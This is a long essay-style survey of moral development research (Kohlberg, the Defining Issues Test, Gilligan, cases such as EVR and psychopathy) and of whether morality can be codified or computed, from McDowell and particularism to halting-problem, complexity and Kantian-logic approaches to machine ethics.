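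Holding back the other 51 boys' interviews was a good precaution, since a manual fitted to seven boys could easily have failed on the rest. But part of the order of the stages follows from Kohlberg's definitions. A stage 4 answer accepts the stage 3 point that Heinz meant well and then overrides it for the sake of society. Nobody could give that answer without understanding stage 3, so we can know this part of the order without twenty years of interviews.

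The evidence is weakest for the highest stages. With the new manual, stage 4 became dominant only when the participants were in their twenties and thirties. Stage 5 first appeared in their mid-twenties and never became common. Kohlberg stopped scoring stage 6, partly because he and other researchers were not finding people who consistently reasoned that way. Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999) note in *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach* that this is a serious problem for the theory, because Kohlberg defined the whole sequence from the perspective of its highest stages.

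Teaching can move people up the scale, at least a little. Kohlberg's student Moshe Blatt led sixth graders through 12 weekly discussions of moral dilemmas and encouraged arguments one stage above those that most of the class used. Over half the pupils rose by a full stage. Later studies usually found gains of a third of a stage or less, which were still larger than those in comparison groups. Blatt noticed that the pupils who said they were most interested changed the most. The stage score measures development but not self-development, because it does not show whether a pupil was trying to become a better person or just enjoyed arguing.

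### From interview to score

Kohlberg's interview falls short of a formal measure, because a scorer has to judge which stage a reason belongs to. Independent scorers mostly agreed, but scoring was slow. In the 1970s the psychologist James Rest and his colleagues developed a multiple-choice alternative, the Defining Issues Test. Kohlberg supported the project but compared it to alchemy, because getting a valid score from ratings and rankings alone seemed too good to be true to him.

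The test has six dilemmas, including Heinz's. After each one the participant reads 12 considerations, rates the importance of each and ranks the top four. A few considerations sound lofty but mean nothing, and are included to catch people trying to fake a high score. For over 20 years the main score was the P score, which counts only "principled" considerations, those written to express stages 5 and 6. A principled consideration earns 4 points if the participant ranks it first, 3 if second, 2 if third and 1 if fourth (Rest, Thoma and colleagues, 1997, *Alchemy and Beyond*). Each dilemma therefore carries 10 points and the whole test 60.

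Suppose Jana ranks a principled item first in every dilemma but puts no other principled item in her top four. She earns 4 points on each of the six dilemmas, or 24 out of 60, so her P score is 40%. The highest possible score is 95%, because some dilemmas offer fewer than four principled items.

A computer can apply this rule, so Rest did formalise something. Rest and colleagues interpret P as the relative importance a person gives to principled considerations. P counts ranking points, so it has a true zero, and Jana has twice as many points as someone who scores 20%. But it is at best an ordinal measure of moral development, because nobody has shown that the step from 20% to 30% represents as much development as the step from 40% to 50%, or that a person who scores zero has no principled thoughts.

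Even who scores higher depends on the weights. Karl ranks principled items third and fourth in every dilemma. With weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, this earns him 3 points each time and a P score of 30%, below Jana's 40%. If the top four places counted equally, Karl would score 50%, with two principled items out of four, and Jana 25%, with one. Rest's group tried dozens of other indices and kept whichever gave the strongest results on a set of tests. These included whether an index separated doctoral students in moral philosophy from junior high school pupils, rose after courses in ethics and correlated with support for civil liberties.

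The chosen index, N2, combines the P ranking with how much higher a person rates the stage 5 and 6 items than the stage 2 and 3 items. In four studies of ethics teaching, with 502 participants in total, N2 detected the change more strongly than P did. The researchers also chose N2 partly because it gave philosophers high scores. Psychologists often choose measures this way, but it means those scores are not independent evidence that philosophers are more morally developed.

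Kohlberg assigned people to stages in a sequence, while P gives them a score such as 37 or 54. Rest's group defended the score by arguing that people use several kinds of reasoning at once and that the mix shifts gradually towards the higher ones. Kohlberg's own data fit this fairly well, since his participants reasoned at their main stage only about two-thirds of the time. The test is still in use. The Center for the Study of Ethical Development's *About the DIT* reports that education accounts for 30% to 50% of the variation in scores in large samples, and the center's list of publications now includes studies that gave the test to language models.

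### Whose development?

Carol Gilligan, who had worked with Kohlberg, objected in 1982 that he had derived his stages entirely from interviews with males. In her view, the stages treat impartial justice as the highest form of morality and leave out an ethic of care, which starts from particular relationships and responsibilities. She argued that women therefore tend to score at stage 3, while men more often reach stages 4 and 5. She traced a different path of development by interviewing women who were deciding whether to have an abortion, and described how some of them moved from relying on others' expectations to relying on their own understanding of care.

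Rest replied that Gilligan had exaggerated the difference in scores, and the Center for the Study of Ethical Development considers his test equally valid for men and women. But equal scores would answer only half of the objection, because if care is a separate strand of moral development, a test of reasoning about justice does not measure it in either sex. Rest and colleagues came close to conceding this in 1999, when they wrote that Kohlberg's theory works best for "macromorality", which concerns laws, institutions and how strangers cooperate, and is little help with many questions about how people treat their friends and families.

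Other critics thought the stages were culturally biased. In many isolated villages, researchers rarely found an adult beyond stage 3. Kohlberg answered that cultures teach different beliefs but that the forms of reasoning are the same everywhere. He thought norms of care work well where everybody knows everybody, so villagers have little reason to develop stage 4 ideas about law. This would explain the scores, but so would Crain's suggestion that villagers keep developing in ways the stages don't capture. Researchers cannot tell which explanation is right from interviews scored only for Kohlberg's stages. Rest's group dropped the claim that the sequence is universal and treated similarity between cultures as an open empirical question.

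Both disputes depend partly on the assumption that later stages are better. Kohlberg argued that people at each stage keep the insights of the one before and can solve a problem that they previously could not. At stage 4 they can see what is wrong with excusing every well-meant theft, and at stage 5 they can see that a well-ordered society can still be unjust. In experiments by Rest, adolescents understood arguments from stages below their own but disliked them, and they preferred the highest stage they heard even when they did not fully understand it. That is some evidence that people find the higher stages more convincing, but not that they are right to, and an argument can also appeal to people because it sounds sophisticated. Rest's group listed "higher is better" among the core assumptions they shared with Kohlberg. Researchers can use interviews to establish the order in which people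 come to reason in certain ways, but calling the last of these ways the best is a moral judgement.

### From judgement to action

Kohlberg expected people at higher stages to behave more consistently, because they rely on more stable standards. Augusto Blasi reviewed 75 studies of moral reasoning and behaviour in 1980 and concluded that the two are related overall, though the findings on cheating and delinquency were mixed. In a study of the 1964 Free Speech Movement at Berkeley, postconventional reasoning was more common among protesters than among similar students who stayed away. The pattern did not hold for some other protests, apparently because no moral principle was at stake. Blasi suggested studying other variables as well, such as how strongly people feel they need to act on their own judgements.

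Rest placed that gap in a general scheme of four components. To act morally, a person has to notice that a situation affects other people (sensitivity), work out which act is right (judgement), give that act priority over other things they want (motivation) and have the persistence and skill to carry it out (character). Someone who finds a wallet might fail to return it because they never think of the owner, wrongly conclude that finders are keepers, want the money more than they want to do the right thing, or mean to write to the owner but never get round to it. The Defining Issues Test measures only the second component, so someone with a high P score can still fail at any of the others.

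Neither Blasi's review nor Rest's scheme can settle the dispute over internalism. Internalists can grant that greed or fear often outweighs the motivation in a moral judgement. They can also accept Rest's scheme by taking his third component to be about whether the motivation that comes with a judgement outweighs other motives. To refute them, researchers would need to find a real amoralist, someone with no motivation to do what he sincerely judges right.

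### Patient EVR

The best-known candidate is a man whom neurologists call EVR. He was a successful professional and happily married until he developed a tumour above the eye sockets. Surgery left him with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (the lower middle part of the front of the brain), and afterwards he divorced twice and went bankrupt through failed business ventures. Standard tests of patients with such damage find little or no loss of intelligence that could explain this behaviour (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017). In 1991 Jeffrey Saver and Antonio Damasio reported that EVR still had his social knowledge and reasoned at a high stage on Kohlberg's dilemmas.

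The philosopher Adina Roskies argued in *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?* (2003) that patients like EVR refute any interesting form of internalism about moral beliefs. Studying EVR has an advantage over comparing groups, because he learned his moral concepts normally and used them for decades before his brain damage. If he still holds the same moral beliefs but no longer feels moved by them, then a person can have a moral belief without the motivation to act on it.

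Michael Cholbi replied that the patients may have no moral beliefs and may reason only hypothetically, as in "if enslaving people is wrong, then so is selling them". In *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs* (2006), Roskies points out that hypothetical reasoning alone can't answer the question "Is it wrong to sell human beings?" To answer yes, a person also needs the premise that enslaving people is wrong, and the patients answer as other people do. Cholbi himself rejected the explanation that they are reporting what others think. He also argued that people who believe something characteristically act on it. Roskies replies that if "characteristically" means always, the argument assumes the internalism in dispute, and if it means usually, the patients can be exceptions.

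Her case for belief is persuasive, but her case that motivation is absent is weaker. Bad marriages and bad investments are not clear examples of someone failing to do what he judges morally right. Most patients who suffer this damage as adults do not steal or attack people, and they often harm themselves more than anyone else. In a gambling experiment with packs of cards, such patients kept choosing packs that lost money in the long run, and their skin did not show the usual stress response before a risky choice. This suggests that they fail to anticipate losses emotionally, which could impair decisions of every kind, but it does not show that they have no motivation at all to keep a promise. Kohlberg's interview also gives people time to think and options already put into words, so EVR may have judged well there but failed to make the same judgements in daily life, rather than made them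 and failed to act on them. Internalists who make their claim only about psychologically normal people need not answer the case.

Damage in infancy has a different effect. Two adults who suffered prefrontal damage before they were 16 months old had normal intelligence, but they lied and stole, and showed no guilt. On Kohlberg's dilemmas they reasoned at the preconventional level, mostly about avoiding punishment. Roskies takes such findings to mean that people need this part of the brain to acquire moral concepts but not to keep or use them. With only two patients this is tentative, but internalists could argue from it that moral feeling might be necessary for learning to make moral judgements, even if a person who has learned can later judge without it.

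### Psychopaths

Psychopathy is a personality disorder marked by shallow emotion, lack of remorse and impulsive or antisocial behaviour. *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, 2010) compared 14 psychopathic offenders at a Dutch forensic hospital with 23 other offenders there and 35 healthy men. The participants answered 21 dilemmas in which harming someone would bring a benefit, usually to other people. Seven involved impersonal harm, such as flipping a switch to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, and 14 involved personal harm, such as pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. All three groups accepted impersonal harm more often than personal harm, and their answers did not differ significantly. Their scores on a questionnaire about moral development did not differ significantly either, averaging 276 for the psychopaths,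 290 for the other offenders and 286 for the healthy men.

Cima and colleagues concluded that normal emotional responses are not necessary for judgements of this kind, but with 14 psychopaths the study could easily have missed a difference. On four of the 11 dilemmas where the harm would benefit others, psychopaths accepted it 20 to 40 percentage points more often than the other groups. Participants also answered "Would you X?", which is a question about what they would do, not whether it would be right. The distinction matters because *Rational, emotional, or both?*, a later paper on psychopathy, cites studies that link psychopathy to choosing such harms but not to judging them right.

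The experiment supports the second half of the title, "don't care", even less. The researchers did not measure how motivated anyone was to act on a particular judgement. They selected the psychopaths with a checklist that gives points for callousness and lack of remorse, so not caring was partly a selection criterion. The men's crimes show that any moral motive they had was too weak to stop them, which an internalist can accept.

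The reply that such people do not make real moral judgements is also stronger here than in EVR's case, because psychopathy usually begins early in life and may have affected how they learned moral concepts. In earlier studies, adult psychopaths tended to judge that wearing pyjamas to a restaurant was as forbidden as hitting a waiter. Eyal Aharoni and colleagues later made the task easier by telling participants that exactly half the items were moral violations and half merely broke a convention. Overall psychopathy scores no longer predicted worse performance, though scores on the emotional component still did. Intelligence explained 54% of the variation in answers, and *Psychopaths and blame* suggests that this is because an intelligent person can pick up the pattern in how other people use moral words. That is close to what internalists mean when they say that an amoralist uses "wrong"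 in inverted commas.

One way to test this reply is to ask people separately about their own standards and society's. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study in which American online workers read dilemmas and said either whether they personally found the action acceptable or whether society would. If psychopathic traits affected only people's knowledge of social rules, the traits should relate to the answers in the same way in both versions of the question. The results suggested that the traits are linked to differences in personal standards as well as in knowledge of the rules. Someone who knows that society condemns an act but personally finds it acceptable is not a counterexample to internalism, because he has not judged the act wrong.

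## Can virtue be reduced to rules or computed? 1979–2026

Kohlberg placed reasoning from universal principles at the top of moral development. In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell (1979) argued that nobody could write down what a good person knows as a set of principles. If he is right, morality cannot be formalised as a finite list of rules that gives the correct verdict in every case. A machine might still reach the correct verdicts without using rules of that kind.

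### Seeing what a situation requires

McDowell starts with the kind person, who reliably acts kindly when the situation calls for it, and does so because it calls for it. A lioness defending her cubs acts on instinct, and someone who helps only for a good reputation needs an extra incentive, so neither shows a virtue. Kindness therefore involves a reliable sensitivity to what situations require, which McDowell compares to perception. It takes more than gentleness, because a kind person must be able to tell when what matters is that one person will be upset and when it is that another person has a right. McDowell concludes that nobody can fully possess one virtue without the rest.

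Virtue would be codifiable if a finite set of rules settled every case. For example, the rule "return lost property to its owner", together with the fact that this wallet belongs to someone, yields the conclusion that one should return it. McDowell finds it quite implausible that any reasonably adult moral outlook could be codified in this way. He argues that however carefully people drew up a code, they would meet cases where applying it mechanically struck them as wrong, even though they had not changed their minds.

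Many philosophers resist this because they think Clara's judgements would be arbitrary without a rule to keep them consistent from case to case. McDowell replies with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2, and the pupil writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1,000. He then writes 1,004 and 1,008, and insists that he is going on in the same way. Everything he had said and done up to 1,000 was compatible with this, so it never showed that he had a mental mechanism that would produce 1,002. We are still right to expect 1,002 from other pupils. McDowell thinks this confidence rests on people's shared sense of what is similar to what, which is part of what the philosopher Stanley Cavell called the "whirl of organism". Even a rule of arithmetic works only among people who find the same continuation natural. Moral judgement depends on the same shared responses,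 so the lack of a formula does not make it arbitrary.

This removes an objection to McDowell's view but does not prove that view. His positive case rests on the claim that exceptions never run out, but a defender of rules can meet each exception with a new clause, such as "unless the owner has thrown it away". McDowell answers that the terms in any formula raise hard cases of their own. For example, it takes judgement to decide whether somebody has thrown away an old bicycle leaning against a bin.

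He also denies that a good person weighs reasons against each other. Suppose Lena misses a party to comfort a friend. Her concern for her friend explains this, but her promise to the host would equally have explained going to the party. McDowell denies that anyone could rank such concerns in advance for every situation. Lena sees her friend's trouble as the fact that matters, and McDowell says it "silences" the other considerations, meaning that in this situation they give her no reason to go. Someone who feels their pull and overcomes it has self-control, which McDowell, following Aristotle, distinguishes from virtue. By this standard Hana, who needed 11 degrees of good will to overcome 9 degrees of greed, has only self-control, so Kant's subtraction cannot describe a fully virtuous person.

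### Reasons that change sides

The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy went further. He argued that a feature can count in favour of one act and against another, a view called holism about reasons. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) says that the fact that a remark would be funny may be a reason to make it, a reason not to make it, or no reason at all, depending on the context. Dancy opposed the view he found in earlier philosophers, that a reason in one case counts the same way in every other.

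Holism rules out some formulas. Let f be 1 if a remark is funny and 0 if it is not, and let g be 1 at a funeral and 0 at a party. Suppose a funny remark scores +1 at a party and −1 at a funeral, and an unfunny remark scores 0 at both. No weighted sum of f and g with fixed weights gives these scores. The funny remark at the party requires a weight of 1 for f, and the unfunny remark at the funeral requires a weight of 0 for g, so the funny remark at the funeral would score 1 instead of −1. But the formula f × (1 − 2g) gives the right score in all four cases.

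A short rule can thus describe a reason that favours an action in some cases and counts against it in others. To show that morality is uncodifiable, Dancy's followers also need McDowell's claim that no finite list can cover the relevant circumstances. Particularists, who doubt the role of moral principles, disagree about how strong their claim should be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, perhaps the strongest defensible version allows that some moral principles may exist, but treats them as crutches that a morally sensitive person would not need.

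### Expertise without rules

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, reached a similar view by studying skills. *Mind over Machine* (1986) describes five stages from novice to expert. A learner driver changes gear when the speedometer reaches a number her instructor gave her, whereas an expert responds to the sound of the engine and the feel of the road, and usually cannot state any rule for what she does. The brothers also had a chess master play at about five seconds a move while adding numbers he heard at about one a second. He still held his own against a slightly weaker master, although the sums presumably left him little capacity to work out moves step by step.

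Around 1990 they applied this model to ethics and used it to criticise Kohlberg. In their view, people fall back on principles when their skill fails them, so Kohlberg was wrong to rank principled reasoning as the highest stage of moral development. On this account, somebody who gives a stage 6 answer about Heinz may, like a driver who recites the manual, be showing knowledge of rules rather than skill.

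The chess experiment supports the claim that experts don't consciously apply rules, but it cannot show that their brains compute nothing. Chess programs now beat every human player. Chess also differs from ethics because wins and losses show who is good at chess, while people who disagree about right and wrong tend to disagree about who the moral experts are.

### What a learner picks up

In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied to the particularists with an argument about learning. A child hears people call a limited number of acts "wrong". She then applies the word to new kinds of acts, and mostly agrees with other speakers. If wrong acts had nothing in common that one could describe in non-moral terms, she would have had nothing to learn from the examples. So wrong acts must share a pattern, even if nobody can state it.

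They also point out that moral judgements respond to descriptive information. If we hear that someone broke a promise, we judge the act wrong. If we learn that breaking it saved a life, we judge it right, and if we then learn that many more people died as a result, we judge it wrong again. Most people can follow these changes in judgement.

McDowell had already considered how people learn from so few examples. He thought assuming a hidden formula makes this harder to understand, because the pupil would have to guess it from the same few cases. On his account, teaching changes which situations strike the pupil as similar, and this works because teacher and pupil share a human nature and a way of life. In *Shapelessness and predication*, Tsu defends the particularists' claim that moral concepts are shapeless, meaning that the things a moral concept applies to share no pattern that can be described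 in non-moral terms. Tsu concludes that Jackson, Pettit and Smith offer no compelling argument against this claim.

A simple calculation supports part of each side's case. Suppose that ten yes-or-no facts describe every case, which makes 1,024 kinds of case, and that a child has learned the verdicts for 1,000 of them. Her lessons are consistent with 2²⁴, or nearly 17 million, ways to fill in the remaining 24. Examples never settle new cases by themselves, so the learner must find some continuations more natural than others, as McDowell says. But if children reliably converge on the same continuation, their verdicts do follow a pattern. The two sides still disagree about whether someone who did not share the moral outlook could recognise what unites the cases.

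### Computable without being codifiable

A set of verdicts is computable if some program gives the right one for every case in a finite number of steps. Computable verdicts need not be codifiable, even though a program is a finite list of instructions, because those instructions may be of the form "multiply this number by 0.37 and add it to that one". Such an instruction doesn't mention wallets or owners, and nobody could act on it as a moral principle. McDowell denies that we can state principles that express what a virtuous person knows, which leaves open whether a program could produce the same verdicts as that person.

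There is a general reason to think that one could. McDowell allows that a physiological mechanism might explain why people go on as we expect. The physical Church–Turing thesis, a widely held hypothesis, states that a computer with enough time and memory can compute anything that a physical system can. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, defends the thesis by arguing that quantum mechanics seems to underlie every physical process and that ordinary computers can simulate quantum systems, though sometimes very slowly. If the thesis is true and Clara's brain produces her verdicts, some program would produce the same ones. This does not show how to find the program, or that Clara's verdicts are correct.

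In 1988 the Dreyfus brothers suggested that neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting numerical weights, might acquire skills without rules. They doubted that a network would generalise as people do unless it shared human needs, desires and emotions. The philosopher Marcello Guarini applied the idea to ethics in 2006. He trained a small network on short descriptions of cases in which one person kills another or lets another die, each labelled acceptable or unacceptable. The descriptions included motives and consequences, since killing in self-defence differs from killing for revenge. He then tested the network on new cases.

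Guarini concluded that a system can classify some non-trivial cases without consulting any moral principle, as Dancy had proposed. But he argued that principles best explain what people do when they reconsider a case because their verdict on it conflicts with their verdict on a similar one. His network also learned from labels supplied by a person, so its success shows only that this person's verdicts had a pattern a network could learn.

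Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, later surveyed 48 systems that people had built or described in detail, including both programs that reason from explicit duties and programs that learn from data. Language models have since extended the learning approach to almost any case someone can put into words, and researchers now test the models' verdicts as they once tested those of Guarini's network.

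### The halting problem

Some critics argue that mathematics itself prevents machines from being moral. They usually start from a theorem that Alan Turing proved in 1936. Some programs stop and others run for ever. A program that counts up from 1 until it reaches 10 will stop, but one that starts from 11 never will. Turing proved that no program can correctly predict, for every program and input, whether that program will stop.

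If such a predictor existed, we could write a contrary program that takes the text of any program and uses the predictor to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text. The contrary program would then run for ever if the prediction was "stops", and stop if the prediction was "runs for ever". When given its own text, it would do the opposite of what the predictor forecast, so no predictor can be right about every program.

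Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, applies this theorem to machines that learn their moral principles from data. He imagines a military drone committed to destroying military targets, minimising collateral damage and respecting international law. It has set a course for an enemy air base when civilians gather there as human shields. The drone starts to reconsider, but its calculation might never end, in which case it would bomb the base without having decided to. Passamonti argues that no "Moral Checking Machine" could rule this out in advance, because it would have to solve the halting problem. He holds that a moral agent must be able to decide in all circumstances, and concludes that these machines cannot be moral agents.

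The conclusion does not follow, because Turing's theorem shows only that no single method can determine, for every program, whether it stops. We can often prove that a particular program stops. Passamonti extends his argument to neural networks on the ground that nobody can interpret what they have learned. But a standard image classifier passes its input through a fixed number of layers and then produces an answer, so we can know that it stops without interpreting what it has learned.

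Time limits answer the argument even for programs that might run for ever. If engineers program the drone to abort the mission when it has no verdict after two seconds, it can no longer bomb the base merely because it is still calculating. Engineers can also easily check whether a program stops within a given number of steps by running it for that many. Passamonti himself requires a moral agent to decide in the time available. Halting is the wrong test for that, because a program that is certain to stop might take a century. He could object that a timeout is not a moral decision, but the engineers had a moral reason for making the drone abort by default, and a pilot with orders to hold fire when in doubt acts in much the same way.

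Passamonti also claims that a human operator would always decide, but people sometimes freeze, faint or deliberate for too long. If moral agents had to be guaranteed to decide in all circumstances, no human would be one either. His argument supports only the sensible demand that engineers choose designs they can prove will reach a decision in time.

### Checking every program and building one

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved a related theorem, that no program can decide, for every program, whether its outputs have a given property, unless the answer is the same for all programs. Suppose we had a checker that could determine, for every program, whether it would ever give an immoral verdict. To find out whether some program P stops, we could write a new program that runs P without showing its output and then, if P finishes, recommends keeping every lost wallet. The new program gives an immoral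 verdict exactly when P stops, so our checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

This does not prevent anyone from building a particular moral program. No general method can decide whether an arbitrary program adds correctly, but engineers can build calculators and prove that they add correctly, because they choose designs simple enough for a proof. To prove a moral program correct, they would also need a standard of correct verdicts, and McDowell questioned whether anyone can state one.

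Fox doubts that Rice's theorem settles even the general case. The theorem covers only properties that depend on a program's outputs, and he thinks a moral program must also be reasonably fast. He imagines a self-driving bus carrying 20 schoolchildren that has less than a second to choose between going over a cliff, hitting a cyclist and hitting a car. A program that deliberated too long in nearly every such situation would not be moral, even if it eventually chose well. If speed is part of being moral, Rice's theorem does not apply, and it remains open whether a general test exists. Fox does not claim that such a test exists, and he proves that some properties outside the theorem's scope are also undecidable.

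If a program must stop within a fixed number of steps, and we have a computable standard of correct verdicts, we can in principle test whether the program always meets that standard. A program that must stop after a million steps can read only a limited amount of input, so a checker could try every possible input and compare each verdict with the standard. This is infeasible in practice, because just 300 yes-or-no facts make about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

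### How much work a verdict takes

The amount of computation is therefore a more serious obstacle than undecidability. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, uses a salad bar as an example. Rating 30 ingredients one by one takes 30 steps, but the ratings are a poor guide because pineapple and sun-dried tomatoes may each be delicious and taste awful together. Finding the best salad for certain means comparing all 1,073,741,823 combinations, which would take 34 years at one a second. A computer that assessed a billion a second would need about one second for 30 ingredients, but 37 years for 60 and 39 billion years for 90. A relief agency has the same problem when it must choose among projects that help or hinder each other.

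Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input, such as its square or cube. Stenseke applies this standard to the main ethical theories and finds that most of the problems they pose are intractable, especially when the best answer is required.

Consequentialists judge acts by their outcomes, so they have to compare plans. With three options at each of 20 steps, there are about 3.5 billion plans, and the agent must also infer causes from uncertain evidence in a world that it can only partly observe. Deontologists judge acts by rules and duties. A single fixed rule can take little computation to apply, but Stenseke finds difficulties with general rules, with logical reasoning about duties, with cases where the right act depends on what others will do, and with the meaning of moral terms. The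 last difficulty is the one McDowell raised about hard cases. Virtue ethics starts from good character and requires the agent to do much of the work by learning, so the difficulty is how many examples and how much computation the learner needs.

Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. The conclusion is limited to perfect machines because results of this kind usually concern the hardest cases and exact solutions. Many also depend on the conjecture that P ≠ NP (roughly, that some problems have solutions that are much easier to check than to find), which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. An agency that picks a good set of projects in an afternoon has not failed morally just because a better set may exist. People face the same limits, and Stenseke suggests that computational complexity can help to show what a moral theory may reasonably require of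 anyone.

### Breadth against depth

If an agent cannot be perfect, it has to decide where to limit its reasoning. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, describe this choice with two quantities. Breadth, b, is the number of individuals or groups the agent keeps distinct plus the number of connections between them. Depth, H, is how many steps ahead it works out the consequences. In their simplest model, the resources needed to reach a verdict are αb + βbHᵖ, where α and β are positive constants and p is at least 1, and this total must not exceed a limit B.

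If α, β and p are all 1 and the budget is 120, an agent with a breadth of 10 can look 11 steps ahead, because 10 + 10 × 11 = 120. With a breadth of 20 it can look 5 steps ahead, and with 40 only 2. Some such trade-off is unavoidable, since following more individuals for more steps takes more operations. The exact formula is an assumption, and it leaves out the computation needed to search among plans, which can grow exponentially.

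Kanwal and colleagues give an example from content moderation, using a network of two extremists, two moderates and one person who connects them. Sanctions reduce polarisation at once but cause resentment, which fades slowly and spreads. All the scores are negative, and those nearer zero are better.

| Steps considered | Sanction the extremists only | Sanction the extremists and the connector |
|---|---|---|
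| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

Two moderators share the same values and know the same facts about the network, but the one who looks two steps ahead sanctions all three people, while the one who looks ten steps ahead spares the connector. The short-sighted choice loses about 0.32 in the long run, a loss that Kanwal and colleagues call moral regret. Too little breadth can cause as large a loss. A moderator who puts the extremists and the connector in one category has to treat them alike, so she cannot choose the better option however far ahead she looks.

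The paper treats ethical theories as different ways of allocating the budget. Utilitarians consider many individuals and add up their welfare, while contractualists consider a few in depth and protect whoever would do worst. Deontologists save effort by excluding some acts from the start, and virtue ethicists respond from trained habit without looking ahead. Kanwal and colleagues call these descriptions caricatures.

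The comparison is not entirely neutral, because it measures every strategy against a single true value, total welfare over time. A Kantian does not keep promises as an easy way to approximate that total, and would not regret keeping one that lowered it. The same assumption limits their definition of moral progress as a fall in expected regret on the same budget, since that definition covers getting better at pursuing a given standard but not discovering that the standard was wrong.

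### A verdict that moves nobody

All these arguments are about whether rules can state verdicts, whether a program can reach them and how much work that takes. But a correct verdict need not move anyone to act. Anna could have the machine that only prints "return it" or "keep it" on her phone, read "return it" and still keep the money. McDowell would say that she does not see the situation as Clara does, because anyone who clearly saw the owner's claim would no longer count the money as a reason to keep the wallet.

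McDowell also imagines a pupil who correctly writes 1,002 and 1,004 after 1,000 but feels that sheer habit has taken over from his reason. The numbers no longer seem to him to go on in the same way. Similarly, a program could match Clara's verdicts without grasping, as she does, why they are right.

Fox's distinction between what a program outputs and how it computes the output makes the problem more precise. One program might look up Clara's verdicts in a table, while another might work out each time what the owner has a claim to. The two could agree on every input, including the changes of circumstance that distinguish Anna, Ben and Clara. If a motive is only a pattern of choices across circumstances, both programs have Clara's motive or neither does. If it also depends on how an agent arrives at its choices, only the second program could have it, and no test of verdicts alone would reveal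 the difference.

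## Programs with duties and guilt, 2000–2026

Since about 2000, researchers in machine ethics have tried to write duties and guilt into programs explicitly. We can't see how Clara decides about a wallet, but if we have a program's code, we can check which parts of a duty or a feeling its design contains.

Early researchers in the field sorted designs by where a machine gets its morality. In a top-down design, programmers choose an ethical theory or a list of duties, and the machine applies it to cases. In a bottom-up design, the machine acquires moral behaviour from examples, trial and error or simulated evolution, as Guarini's network did from labelled cases. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson trace the distinction to a 2000 paper by the philosopher Colin Allen and two colleagues. Tolmeijer and colleagues note that Allen's group had added hybrids of the two by 2005.

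Top-down designs face McDowell's problem of exceptions, and bottom-up designs have other problems. The ethicist Wendell Wallach pointed out that to evolve a moral program, engineers must first specify what makes one program more moral than another (Wallach (2007)). He also suspected that evolution might depend on greed. He suggested using the developmental stages of Piaget, Kohlberg and Gilligan, if anyone could build a machine able to progress through them.

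Allen and Wallach thought that both designs might need further capacities, above all emotion. Arkin, in *Moral Emotions for Robots*, quotes their 2006 remark that recent research suggests "emotional input is essential to rational behavior". Wallach suggested that a machine without greed or panic could consider more options than a person and judge them more evenly, and he asked whether adding feelings would remove that advantage.

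### Kant's test as a program

Powers (2006), in *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, argued that ethical theories made of rules suit machines because computers handle rules well. He chose the first version of Kant's categorical imperative, which tells people to act only on a maxim that they can also will as a universal law. A program would put the maxim into logical form, replace "I" with "everyone" and look for a contradiction. If universalising the maxim produces a contradiction, the act is forbidden. If universalising the omission of the act produces one, the act is obligatory. If neither does, the act is merely permissible.

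Powers considered three versions of this test, and the maxim "when I find a wallet, I keep it" shows how they differ. The first requires only consistency, so the maxim passes, because "everyone who finds a wallet keeps it" does not contradict itself. In an earlier paper, *Deontological Machine Ethics*, Powers had warned that such a test might forbid only obviously contradictory maxims.

The second version adds common-sense "buttressing" rules, such as that people stop carrying cash if nobody ever returns it. Rules like this have exceptions, so the program needs non-monotonic reasoning, in which a new fact can cancel an earlier conclusion. For example, we expect people to believe a promise until we learn that it comes from a known cheat. The third version checks whether the maxim coheres with the maxims the machine has already accepted, so the verdict depends on those maxims.

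### A false promise, step by step

The computer scientist Taylor Olson published a system of the second kind in April 2026, the Formula of the Universal Law Logic. In *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026), Olson follows philosophers such as Christine Korsgaard, who hold that a maxim fails if acting on it would no longer achieve its purpose in a world where everyone did so.

Karli wants money to travel. She considers promising her friend Jan that she will repay a loan, although she has no intention of doing so. Olson writes a maxim as an action done for a purpose:

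For(Does(Karli, false promise to Jan), Karli has travel money)

To universalise it, the program puts "everyone" in place of Karli and "someone" in place of Jan. The result is that everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to someone. A person has to supply three background facts:

- B1: somebody besides Karli wills to have travel money;
- B2: a promise to repay brings in money only if the other person believes it;
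- B3: people believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones.

The logic also has rules about rational agents. Whoever wills something wills everything that follows from it and does not will its opposite. Whoever acts on a maxim must take the action to be a cause of the purpose. The proof then runs as follows:

1. Karli wills the universal law. By B1 somebody else wants travel money, so in the world she wills, somebody makes a false promise.
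2. By B3, nobody in that world believes promises to repay.
3. By B2, no such promise brings in money there, and that includes Karli's.
4. Karli also wills to act on her maxim in that world, so she must will that her promise brings in money.
5. She therefore wills that her promise does and does not bring in money. This is a contradiction, so her maxim is impermissible.

The proof reaches the verdict Kant wanted, but it doesn't need the universal law. Karli's own maxim already includes a false promise, and under B3 a single false promise anywhere destroys everybody's belief in promises. We can therefore delete steps 1 and B1, start from Karli's lie and reach the same contradiction. Kant objected that a liar makes an exception of herself while relying on everyone else's honesty, but this proof doesn't depend on what anyone else does.

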